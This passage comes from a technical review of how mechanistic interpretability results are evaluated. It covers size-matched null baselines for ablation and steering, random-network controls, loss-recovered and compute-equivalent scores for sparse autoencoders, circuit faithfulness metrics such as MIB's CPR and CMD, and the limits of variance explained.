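A researcher can use a null baseline, which compares the ablation with an equally large disturbance at the same place, without having to decide which activations are normal. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* for an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence while updating a running state. The method would work the same way in a language model.

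1. Record the block's output x on an image and its average output x̄ over a reference set. Mean ablation replaces x with x̄, which amounts to adding the perturbation Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream.
2. Shuffle the entries of Δ, called channels. If Δ were (3, 0, −4), the shuffled version might be (−4, 3, 0). Both have length 5, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed. Use the same shuffle for every image.
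3. Add the shuffled perturbation at the same place and measure the loss of accuracy. Repeat with other shuffles and average the results.
4. Subtract this loss from the loss under the real ablation. The difference is the content effect. It is positive if the real ablation does more damage than the null.

Kousar and Zia used ten shuffles per block and all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. In the smallest of three MambaVision models, removing one block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than removing any other block. Shuffled perturbations at that block lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. The model is especially sensitive to disturbance there, so the large ablation effect does not show that the block's content matters more than that of other blocks, although a standard analysis would have ranked it the most important.

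Averaged over the 12 blocks of that model, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. That interval falls within the equivalence margin Kousar and Zia had set, 0.10 points in either direction, so they concluded that the average content effect was practically zero. They set the margin after a pilot with one shuffle per block and before the main runs. Different shuffles of the same block typically gave results up to 0.17 points apart, so a content effect below 0.10 would be smaller than the usual gap between two equally valid shuffles. Removing a block did 0.34 points of damage on average, and the margin was 30% of that.

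These reasons are not entirely convincing. Averaging over ten shuffles removes much of the noise, so noise in individual shuffles isn't a good reason to ignore a smaller effect. Also, 30% of the damage is not obviously negligible. The average can also hide effects of opposite sign, but the results for single blocks were similar. Only one of the 12 blocks had a significant content effect, of 0.19 points, after correction for multiple tests.

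The test would be useless if the null always matched the real ablation, so Kousar and Zia also ran it on two image classifiers without Mamba blocks. The real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the null in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T, so the test can detect content effects.

MambaVision's smaller content effects partly reflect the smaller damage from removing its blocks. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated a content share, which compares the typical size of the content effects with the typical size of the damage:

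content share = √[Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d²]

Here C is a block's content effect, v is the sampling variance of C, d is the damage from removing the block, and the sums run over all blocks. A share of 0 means the nulls reproduce all the damage, and 1 means the content effects are as large as the damage. The share was 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision model, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. Content matters about as much in that MambaVision model as in Swin-T, relative to the damage.

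Shuffling has a weakness, because it can put large values into channels where values are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia tried a second null that kept every value in its channel but flipped signs at random. In MambaVision, it gave nearly the same average content effect as shuffling, −0.005 points. This second null is a weaker test because about half the signs stay the same, so those channels still match the real ablation. Neither null controls for direction, so a block whose output happens to lie in a sensitive direction will seem to have a content effect.

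The result also depends on the outcome measure. Almost every block had a significant content effect on the log-probability of the correct class, though none exceeded about 0.1 nats. The rank of the correct class among the 1,000 options changed about equally under real and shuffled perturbations. The content of a single block therefore seems to affect the model's confidence more than which classes it favors.

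Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals combined, depending on the type and the size of the model, because the blocks partly compensate for one another. In the smallest model, removing the six attention blocks one at a time lowered performance by about 3 points in total, but removing them together lowered it by 20.6. The corresponding null applied the same shuffle to the perturbations of all the blocks within a stage, so that they still reinforced one another, and lowered performance by 7.8 points. About 12.8 points of the damage therefore depended on what the blocks computed, even though single removals had shown almost no content effect.

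### The same question for steering

When a researcher adds a "less sycophantic" direction and the model agrees with users less often, the cause may be the direction's content or the disturbance. The usual control is a random vector of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, argue that this isn't a fair comparison, because equally long vectors can disturb a model by very different amounts. For a small push of strength c along direction v, the KL divergence between the original and steered predictions is approximately

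KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small push in each direction changes the model's predictions. If vᵀFv is four times as large for the steering direction as for a random one, equally strong pushes will cause four times the KL divergence. The random direction then does less partly because later layers mostly ignore it. To match the disturbance, the researcher has to push twice as hard along the random direction.

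Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every direction until its KL divergence on unrelated prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. They tested an anti-sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B, another Alibaba model. To build it, they took pairs of examples that differ in sycophancy, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences. They compared this direction with 320 draws from each of three null families:

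- Isotropic directions are completely random.
- PCA directions are random combinations of the eight directions in which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized directions come from the same pairs as the real one, but a coin toss decides whether to reverse each pair's difference before averaging.

The real direction moved the score, a logit difference, by 4.23. The isotropic directions moved it by 1.12 on average, so disturbing the model this much produced about a quarter of the effect. No isotropic or PCA direction matched the real direction's effect. Four of the 320 sign-randomized directions did, which gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/(320 + 1) = 0.0156. This is above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set in advance, so the real direction failed this comparison.

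The sign-randomized directions were a demanding comparison because many of them resembled the real direction. If all the pairs had exactly the same difference, reversing about half of them would leave a very short average, pointing either the same way as the original or the opposite way. Matching the KL divergence would then scale it back up to full strength, so about half the randomized directions would be identical to the real one. The actual pairs were less uniform, but a quarter of the randomized directions still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The four that matched its effect had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. The anti-sycophancy direction's failure to beat these four is weak evidence against it, because they share much of its content.

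Luo and colleagues also required the direction to work on its least favorable items. They sorted its effects on the 128 test items and compared the seventh smallest with the same statistic for the null directions. The direction's seventh-smallest effect was −1.50, so steering moved the score the wrong way on at least seven items. The direction failed this test against all three families of null directions. The researchers don't know how often the test would detect a direction that really is specific, but in a later study, a direction that steers a model from English into French passed the complete set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

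Other results suggest that the anti-sycophancy direction did more than disturb the model. Subtracting it instead of adding it lowered the score by 3.90, whereas a general loss of quality would probably move the score the same way in both cases. But the direction is not unique, since directions with a similarity to it of only about 0.3 produced 73% of the full effect.

A steering direction may also not do what its label suggests. Luo and colleagues tested anti-sycophancy directions in two models, with two scoring methods, on questions where the user was wrong and matching questions where the user was right. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score on questions where the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score on questions where the user was right, which suggests that the model had become more inclined to disagree rather than better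 at correcting mistakes.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports more favorable results. Raj steered four models towards and away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, and limited how much the steering could reduce performance on standard tests. Across 109 settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The average change was close to zero for all three kinds of null direction, which included sign-randomized directions and random directions matched on KL divergence.

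This is good evidence that learned directions do more on average than random ones, but the near-zero averages for random directions could hide strong effects. A sign-randomized direction is about as likely to point away from the real direction as towards it, so strong effects of opposite sign cancel out. Raj also averages over steering towards and away from each behavior, which would largely cancel out any disturbance that always pushed the answers the same way. Comparing each learned direction with the most extreme null directions avoids this problem, but Raj drew only 20 null directions per family for each setting and treats that comparison as descriptive.

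### What it means to fail to beat a null

In the chatbot example, if ablating random directions of matched strength lowered the flattery rate by anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3 points, the one-point drop from ablating the flattery feature would fall within that range. The drop would be real, but the researcher couldn't attribute it to the feature's content.

The researcher also hasn't shown that the content has no effect. The failure may be due to using too few null directions. Luo and colleagues began with 100 per family, which could never have given a corrected p-value below 3/101, or about 0.03, however strong the real direction was. The null may also contain some of the content, as the sign-randomized directions did, or it may do more damage than the ablation for reasons unrelated to the content, as in the first layer of DeiT-Small. Other components may also make up for the missing one, so its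 content matters only when they are missing too.

A researcher needs an equivalence test on the content effect to argue that content makes no practical difference. Kousar and Zia have an equivalence result for the average block of MambaVision. Luo and colleagues don't have one for the anti-sycophancy direction, so they describe their result as a failure to establish specificity rather than evidence that the direction has no effect.

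### Explanations of untrained networks

Interpretability methods can also find apparent structure in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The neuroscientists had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

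Méloux and colleagues collect similar results from AI. Maps of which parts of an image influence a classifier can look plausible even with the classifier's weights randomized. Sparse autoencoders find features that seem interpretable in randomly initialized transformers, and methods for finding circuits and matching networks to algorithms can also produce apparent explanations of random networks. Méloux and colleagues also ran 300 sentences from movie reviews through a randomly initialized version of the language model BERT. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) predicted this better than chance.

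A probe can detect a review's sentiment from the activations of a network with random weights. Such a network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so the activations still depend on whether the review contained a word like "terrible", and the probe can learn to use that. The probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that training taught the network to represent sentiment.

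The proposed remedy is to use random networks as the null baseline. The researcher randomizes the weights of the same architecture B times, applies the same interpretability method to each version, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues compared trained models with 20 random networks in each of three probing experiments. Every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better. The third experiment predicted the locations of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random versions, even though those versions kept the trained word embeddings, which already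 contain some geographic information.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a trained layer has to beat all of them to reach significance. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and the later layers showed a rising advantage over the random networks.

Méloux and colleagues call this test "a very low bar", since passing it shows only that the trained network differs from a random one. They think the more basic problem is that many incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions it should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error, then report the range of explanations that fit. Researchers can measure how large a component's effect is under a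 given intervention, but they can't determine from the data whether the behavior happens in that component, because several pathways may each be enough to produce it.

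## What does the fraction of loss recovered measure?

Researchers often test an explanation of a large part of a model, such as all the activations at one layer, by substituting it for that part and measuring how well the model still works. They usually report the result as a fraction of loss recovered. This score depends heavily on what the researcher counts as 0%, so a score above 90%, which is common, doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation has missed very little.

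### One reconstruction, three scores

Suppose a researcher runs a model and replaces every activation vector at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The fraction of loss recovered is

1 − (loss with the reconstruction − original loss) / (loss under the baseline ablation − original loss)

A perfect copy scores 100%. A reconstruction that does as much damage as the baseline ablation scores 0%.

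Suppose the original loss is 2 nats and the loss with the reconstruction is 3 nats. If setting all the activations at that layer to zero gives a loss of 13, the score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. With a milder baseline ablation that gives a loss of 6, the same reconstruction scores 75%, and with a baseline loss of 4 it scores 50%. In all three cases the reconstruction raises the loss by one nat, so the model typically gives the right token only 37% of its former probability.

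A loss of 13 nats is easy to beat. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports a real baseline that is even higher. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, raised the loss from 2.54 to 30.36. On that scale, a reconstruction that raised the loss by a full nat would still score 96%.

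The same data show why scores from different places in a model are not comparable. Zeroing the output of the MLP block at layer 13 raised the loss by only 0.045 nats, because the rest of the residual stream was still there. A reconstruction that raised the loss by 0.045 nats would therefore score 0% if it replaced the MLP output, 99.8% if it replaced the residual stream, and about −220% if it replaced the output of the attention block.

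Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They consider mean ablation a better-justified baseline, partly because an SAE that uses almost no features can still output something close to the average activation, which raises its score under zero ablation. But they also point out that changing the baseline at one place in the model only rescales and shifts the scores there, so it can't change which of two SAEs scores higher. This is a good defense of using the score to compare two kinds of SAE, as they did, but it doesn't justify reading 91% as the share of the model that an SAE explains. They suggest that the plain increase in loss may be more informative, and they reported this increase in later work.

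Scores can also exceed 100%. At one place in Gemma-7B, inserting the reconstruction lowered the loss. The researchers found that the text they used differed from Gemma's training data, and that even replacing the activations with their average lowered the loss. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for studying vision models, reports several layers where SAE reconstructions lowered an image model's loss, possibly by removing noise, though the cause is unclear. A score of 100% therefore means only that the average loss is unchanged, not that the reconstruction is accurate.

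### Converting lost performance into training compute

An increase in loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much compute it takes to reduce loss by that amount. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes expressing the increase as lost training compute. The researcher plots loss against training compute for a series of models, then finds how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the large model with the SAE inserted.

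OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4. Against zero ablation, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

Both figures can be right because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose the loss is

2 × C^(−0.05)

where C is the compute as a fraction of what the original model used. A model trained with a tenth of the compute then has a loss of 2.24. On the scale of the first example, where zero ablation adds 11 nats, an increase of 0.24 nats still scores 98%. The reconstruction with a loss of 3, which scored 91%, is worth about 0.03% of the original compute.

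In a more recent example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters) into about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs about 205 at each token. They tested how well the model works with various combinations of pieces removed or weakened. The table shows four of their results. The third column, which is not from the paper, shows how each result would look if the baseline ablation added 11 nats.

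| Pieces in use | Increase in loss | Score on an 11-nat scale | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 nats | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 0.13 nats | 98.8% | 26.9% |
| All pieces with importance above 0 | 0.23 nats | 97.9% | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 0.31 nats | 97.2% | 8.0% |

Scores that differ by less than three points on the 11-nat scale correspond to anything from 82% to 8% of the training compute.

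Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one other published result using this measure, the one for GPT-4. They consider their own result favorable because they decomposed a whole model, while OpenAI replaced the activations at a single layer. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. The two results also use slightly different scales. Bushnaq and colleagues read the compute from their model's own training curve, so 27% means that the model had reached the same loss 27% of the way through training, and a large model stopped early is not the same as a smaller model trained to completion.

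Few researchers use the conversion, partly because it requires a series of similar models of different sizes, which is expensive to train and which outside researchers may not have. It also requires an accurate curve. If the exponent in the example were −0.07 instead of −0.05, the reconstruction with a loss of 3 would correspond to 0.3% of the compute, ten times as much. Supporters reply that small models cost little compared with the large one, and that many developers train them anyway.

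Some researchers also object that the figures are hard to compare across places in a network. Even a bad replacement for the output of one attention block usually does little damage, whereas a bad replacement for the residual stream can do much more, because the stream carries everything the model has computed so far. This is true, but every score based on reconstruction has the same problem. The conversion at least avoids the need to choose a baseline ablation.

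The 10% figure for GPT-4 does not mean that the SAE found a tenth of the model's features. A large model might lose many rarely used abilities and still predict ordinary text well, or it might keep them all and become slightly worse at everything. A high figure wouldn't show that anyone understands the features either. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited features could copy activations perfectly, without explaining anything, by assigning a separate feature to every possible activation.

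They tested understanding more directly in GPT-2 by replacing each feature's activation with a value predicted from a simple explanation of the feature. Each explanation was a list of text patterns that should activate it. In the best case, the model did better than one that predicts each token from the previous token alone, but the explanations did not account for most of what the SAE had preserved.

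The part that an SAE misses can also matter more than its size suggests. Researchers who trace circuits through SAE features have to add an "error node" for whatever the features leave out. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that this node is often among the largest contributors to the result. The paper also reports that when such features replace parts of a model, the resulting model gives the original's output in only about half of cases, even for fairly simple behaviors.

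### A behavior can vanish without moving the average

Both measures depend on the average loss over a large body of text, which is a poor way to detect damage to a rare behavior.

Suppose a behavior concerns one token in 10,000, and a reconstruction fails to preserve it, raising the loss on each of those tokens by 3 nats. The model now gives the right token in those positions about a twentieth of its former probability. The average loss rises by only 0.0003 nats, so the reconstruction scores 99.997% on the 11-nat scale. Converting the loss to compute also shows little change, since on the curve above it corresponds to 99.7% of the original compute.

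The increase may also be hard to detect. A million tokens of text contain about 100 where the behavior matters. If the reconstruction changed the loss only at those tokens, the paired z-score would be about 10. But a real reconstruction changes the loss slightly at almost every token. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error over a million independent tokens is 0.0005 nats, and the z-score is 0.6. With 100 million tokens the z-score would be 6, but the researcher still couldn't tell from the average whether one behavior had vanished or the model had become slightly worse at everything.

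Measuring the loss only at the tokens where the behavior matters would help, but the baseline also needs to change. If zero ablation also adds 11 nats at those tokens, a reconstruction that adds 3 nats scores 73%, which still sounds respectable. It scores 0% against a baseline that removes only the behavior, because that baseline adds the same 3 nats.

This remedy works only for behaviors that someone has thought to test. That is a serious limitation for a safety claim, because the most concerning behavior may be one that nobody has seen yet. Researchers can search for failures instead of averaging over them. Bushnaq and colleagues did something similar by letting an optimizer choose how far to remove the pieces their method had marked as unneeded, to do as much damage as possible. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 25 after 160 steps. They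 argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack. The search covers combinations of pieces on ordinary text, so it could miss a behavior that appears only on unusual prompts.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers have also used this ratio to grade explanations of how a model computes something, an early example being *Causal scrubbing*, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research introduced in 2022. An explanation usually implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given part of the model. Suppose the explanation is that one attention head in a bracket-checking model responds only to whether the first bracket is an opening one. The researcher can replace the head's output with its output on any other sequence that starts with the same type of bracket. After making every replacement the explanation allows, the researcher measures the loss again. If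 the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change.

The method expresses the result as a percentage of loss recovered. The baseline is the loss when the model's answers are paired with inputs at random, rather than the loss after an ablation.

This baseline can also be very easy to beat. In an early application to a small model that classified sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced, one explanation recovered 72% of the loss, even though the model's predictions after the replacements were worse than a constant guess. Its loss was then 1.22 nats. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, and predicting that probability every time would have given a loss of 0.57 nats. The explanation still scored 72% because the original model was so confident that giving its answers to the wrong sequences produced an average loss of more than 4 nats.

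The researchers replied that the explanation was still informative. They argued that the replacements left the model as confident as before, so each mistake added a lot to the loss, and that adjusting its confidence might have made the loss much lower. That is plausible, but it means the percentage reflects the model's confidence as well as the quality of the explanation.

Opposite effects on different inputs can also cancel in the average, so a wrong explanation can recover all of the loss. Comparing the loss on each input separately would reveal this.

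### Circuit faithfulness

A circuit's faithfulness is how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior on a task when researchers ablate everything outside it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and "empty" means that every component is ablated. This is the loss-recovered formula with a different outcome. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.9 for the circuit, faithfulness is 2.4/3.0, or 80%.

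In 2023, researchers described a circuit for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small and reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. It is the best-known circuit and has shaped much of the later work. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. When they varied the procedure for the name-completion circuit, the scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

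Several choices mattered:

- Ablating connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole components. The median was well above 100% when the test also respected the token positions that the circuit specifies, although this test matches the original hypothesis most closely.
- Substituting activations from another prompt gave lower scores than substituting averages.
- Scores rose with the number of prompts used to calculate those averages.
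- Scores were higher when the two names appeared in one order than in the other.

The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 2.5/3.25, or 77%, while the average of the ratios is (67% + 200%)/2, or 133%. A prompt on which the full model's logit difference is only slightly above zero can dominate the second calculation, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

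Even with a fixed procedure, the circuit did much better or much worse than the full model on many individual prompts, which the reported average did not show. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit should have low variance as well as a good average, since otherwise it may partly be a set of components whose errors cancel out.

They also argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit also has to determine that a name is needed.

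To check this, Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer that researchers had built by hand, so its workings were fully known. It calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about each character's position. Positions are the same in every input, so substituting activations from another input preserves that information, and the circuit doesn't have to include the connection. Zero ablation replaces the activations with zeros, which removes the information, so the connection has to be part of the circuit. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model and concluded that all three made mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms found it perfectly.

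### What the MIB benchmark changed

MIB tries to make faithfulness scores comparable by fixing the prompts and the alternative prompt that supplies the replacement activations in each case. It also includes randomly chosen circuits as a control. MIB grades methods rather than single circuits. Each method ranks the model's connections by importance, and MIB measures the faithfulness of ten circuits built from the top-ranked connections, ranging in size from 0.1% to 100% of all connections.

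Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes, so they replaced it with two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 1.3, CPR rewards the extra 0.3 and CMD penalizes it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition based on MIB, recommends CPR for finding components that help a model do a task well. It recommends CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behavior, and most safety questions call for this kind of explanation.

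The score still depends on the choice of ablation. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, a fast method for estimating the importance of connections had a CMD of 0.03 when it used activations from the matched alternative prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations. Random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected the gap between the two ablations, because the final test also uses the matched prompts. Fixing the procedure makes scores comparable, but doesn't show that this ablation is right for every purpose.

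MIB also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked connections in the true circuit above others 81% of the time. A slower method, which measures the exact effect of ablating each connection separately, did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Yet this slower method had the best CMD of any method on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The researchers ran it on fewer examples, and the two results come from different models, so they don't prove that a faithful circuit can be wrong. But they are a reason not to assume that a circuit with a good faithfulness score is the true one.

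*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD, one of the new scores, can penalize a method for ranking heads correctly. Some heads work against the right answer. If a method correctly ranks these heads as important, its smaller circuits will include them, perform worse than the full model, and get a poor CMD.

### Scores that measure removal as well as recovery

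*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to CPR and CMD. Both give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so half of each score comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model. Almost any ranking does well at that size, and a circuit that large explains little. The paper's circuit recognition score (CRS) puts circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which gives much more weight to small circuits. It also counts any faithfulness above 1 as 1.

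They show that the choice of summary metric can change which ranking of components scores better. In a grammar task on Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovered the behavior even with its smallest circuits. Another recovered nothing until the circuit contained about 1% of the components, and then exceeded the full model's performance. The second ranking scored better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06, where lower is better), but the first scored better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59). However, CRS cannot distinguish a circuit that matches the full model's performance from one that greatly exceeds it.

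They also add two scores for what happens when a researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. Both use the same kind of ratio:

kill = [m(full model) − m(circuit ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

net = kill on the target task − average kill on other tasks

The kill score measures how much the model depends on the circuit. The net score measures whether the damage is specific to the task, and its calculation caps the first term at 1 and counts any improvement on another task as zero.

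A circuit can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. On Qwen3-1.7B, one standard method matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative for three, so removing its circuits hurt the other tasks more than the intended one. The same heads appeared repeatedly in its circuits for different tasks. Another method, Matryoshka Attribution, had the best worst-case faithfulness, but its net score was also negative on at least one task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to training. Matryoshka Attribution is trained by ablating everything outside the circuit, which is how researchers measure faithfulness, and it does best on that test. Their own method is trained by ablating the circuit itself, which is how they measure kill, and it does best on that test.

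Other recent studies have added controls rather than new summaries. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured faithfulness with KL divergence, so a circuit cannot gain by outperforming the full model. They also compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how much the effect of a fixed set of heads changes with the ablation used. Its null baseline repeats the whole search for important heads on data with shuffled labels. According to the paper, beating this null does not show that the chosen heads are the only ones that matter or the smallest sufficient set.

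*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) also applies the ratio to behaviors that matter for safety, namely refusal and sycophancy. It calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between a normal and a corrupted run. It also reports a separate score for removing the circuit and does not cap values at 100%. These are sensible precautions, but the 85% threshold is a convention from earlier work, and no one has shown that a circuit that meets it is complete enough to rely on. The score is also an average, so the missing 15% could be spread evenly over all prompts or concentrated in the few where the model should have refused.

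High faithfulness does not guarantee that a circuit will be useful for changing a model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compares faithfulness scores with the results of using the circuits. For pruning, which permanently deletes the parts of a model outside the circuit, faithfulness measured by activation patching sometimes predicted the wrong outcome. In the clearest case, more faithful circuits preserved less of the model's performance, though the direction of the relationship varied between tasks. For quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, a faithfulness score based on ablation did predict how much performance survived. In a third test, which froze 70% of the model, using a circuit to choose the other 30% protected the model's coherence no better than choosing at random. *CircuitKIT* therefore recommends measuring the result of an intervention directly instead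 of inferring it from faithfulness.

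## What does variance explained by features say about what a model uses?

Variance explained, which researchers routinely report for new sparse autoencoders, compares a model's activations before and after a substitution, whereas loss recovered and faithfulness compare its outputs. The score weights each feature by how much it moves the activations, but a model can rely heavily on something that hardly moves them. Features that explain 90% of the variance therefore may not cover 90% of what the model uses.

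### Two features, one ten times as large

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual formula:

variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, x̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always equals the average activation scores 0.

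Suppose a layer holds just two numbers, (10a, b), where a is +1 for English prompts and −1 for others, and b is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The two features are independent, and each takes its two values equally often. Later layers give the second number ten times as much weight as the first, so both features affect the output equally.

The first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, for a total of 101. A reconstruction that copies the first number and sets the second to its average, zero, has a mean squared error of 1, so it explains 1 − 1/101, or 99%, of the variance. But a model running on this reconstruction can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it can no longer refuse only the harmful ones.

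A different reconstruction could copy the second number exactly but get the first wrong by 1, so that 10 becomes 9 or 11. It would also score 99%, and the model could still use both features. If the network wrote both features at the same amplitude and later layers adjusted their weights to compensate, the model would behave the same, but dropping b would lower the score to 50%.

The standard SAE training objective favors dropping small features. If a feature has strength A and is at right angles to the others, it contributes (A − z)² + λz to the objective, where z is the activation the SAE gives it. The minimum is at z = A − λ/2, or at zero if A is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature of strength 10 gets an activation of 9, and a feature of strength 1 gets none. Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features instead, but training still favors the features that reduce the error most.

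Rare features contribute little to variance explained, as they do to the average loss. A feature that adds a fixed vector on a fraction p of tokens contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p). A feature present on one token in 10,000 therefore contributes about 1/2,500 as much variance as an equally strong feature present on half of all tokens.

### Networks that compute both features equally well

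Real networks represent features at very different amplitudes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on tasks where they knew which features mattered. One was a small four-layer network with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. It learned an easy task, outputting the value of one input, and a hard task, outputting whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It did both perfectly on new data.

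The researchers then examined the last layer before the outputs and used regression to measure how much of the variation in its activations each feature's value could predict. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper about the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation and the hard feature around 5%.

The hard feature explained only a small share of the variance, but it still controlled the network's answers on the hard task. When the researchers pushed the activations along the hard feature's direction, they could reverse those answers without changing the answers on the easy task, unless the push was extremely large. Pushing along the easy feature's direction likewise reversed only the easy answers, with the same exception. Reversing the hard answers took a much smaller push than reversing the easy ones, as it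 would in the two-number example.

Part of the gap came from learning order, since networks usually learn easy features first. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part arose because a network can compute a hard feature, such as whether a sum is odd, through various intermediate steps that also take up variance. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard task first and also counted all activity that depended on the four relevant inputs. A researcher who looks only for the hard feature itself will therefore find 5%, which understates how much of the layer serves the hard task.

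The variance a feature explained also depended on other properties that had little to do with its importance. Features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, partly for the arithmetical reason above. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally explained more variance. The bias doesn't always favor the easier feature. In one type of image classifier, an object's shape explained more variance than its color, although color was easier to learn. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias with a simple rule.

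These biases can mislead common methods of analysis. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most. In the small network, the top two components showed two clean clusters defined entirely by the easy feature, so a researcher could easily conclude that the network did only the easy task. Comparisons between networks were misleading too, because a network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task.

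These were mostly small networks trained to report features the researchers had chosen, so we can't tell from the results how large the bias is in a modern language model. Still, the results show that a feature's small share of the variance is poor evidence that it plays a small role in the model.

### Are the errors worse than random?

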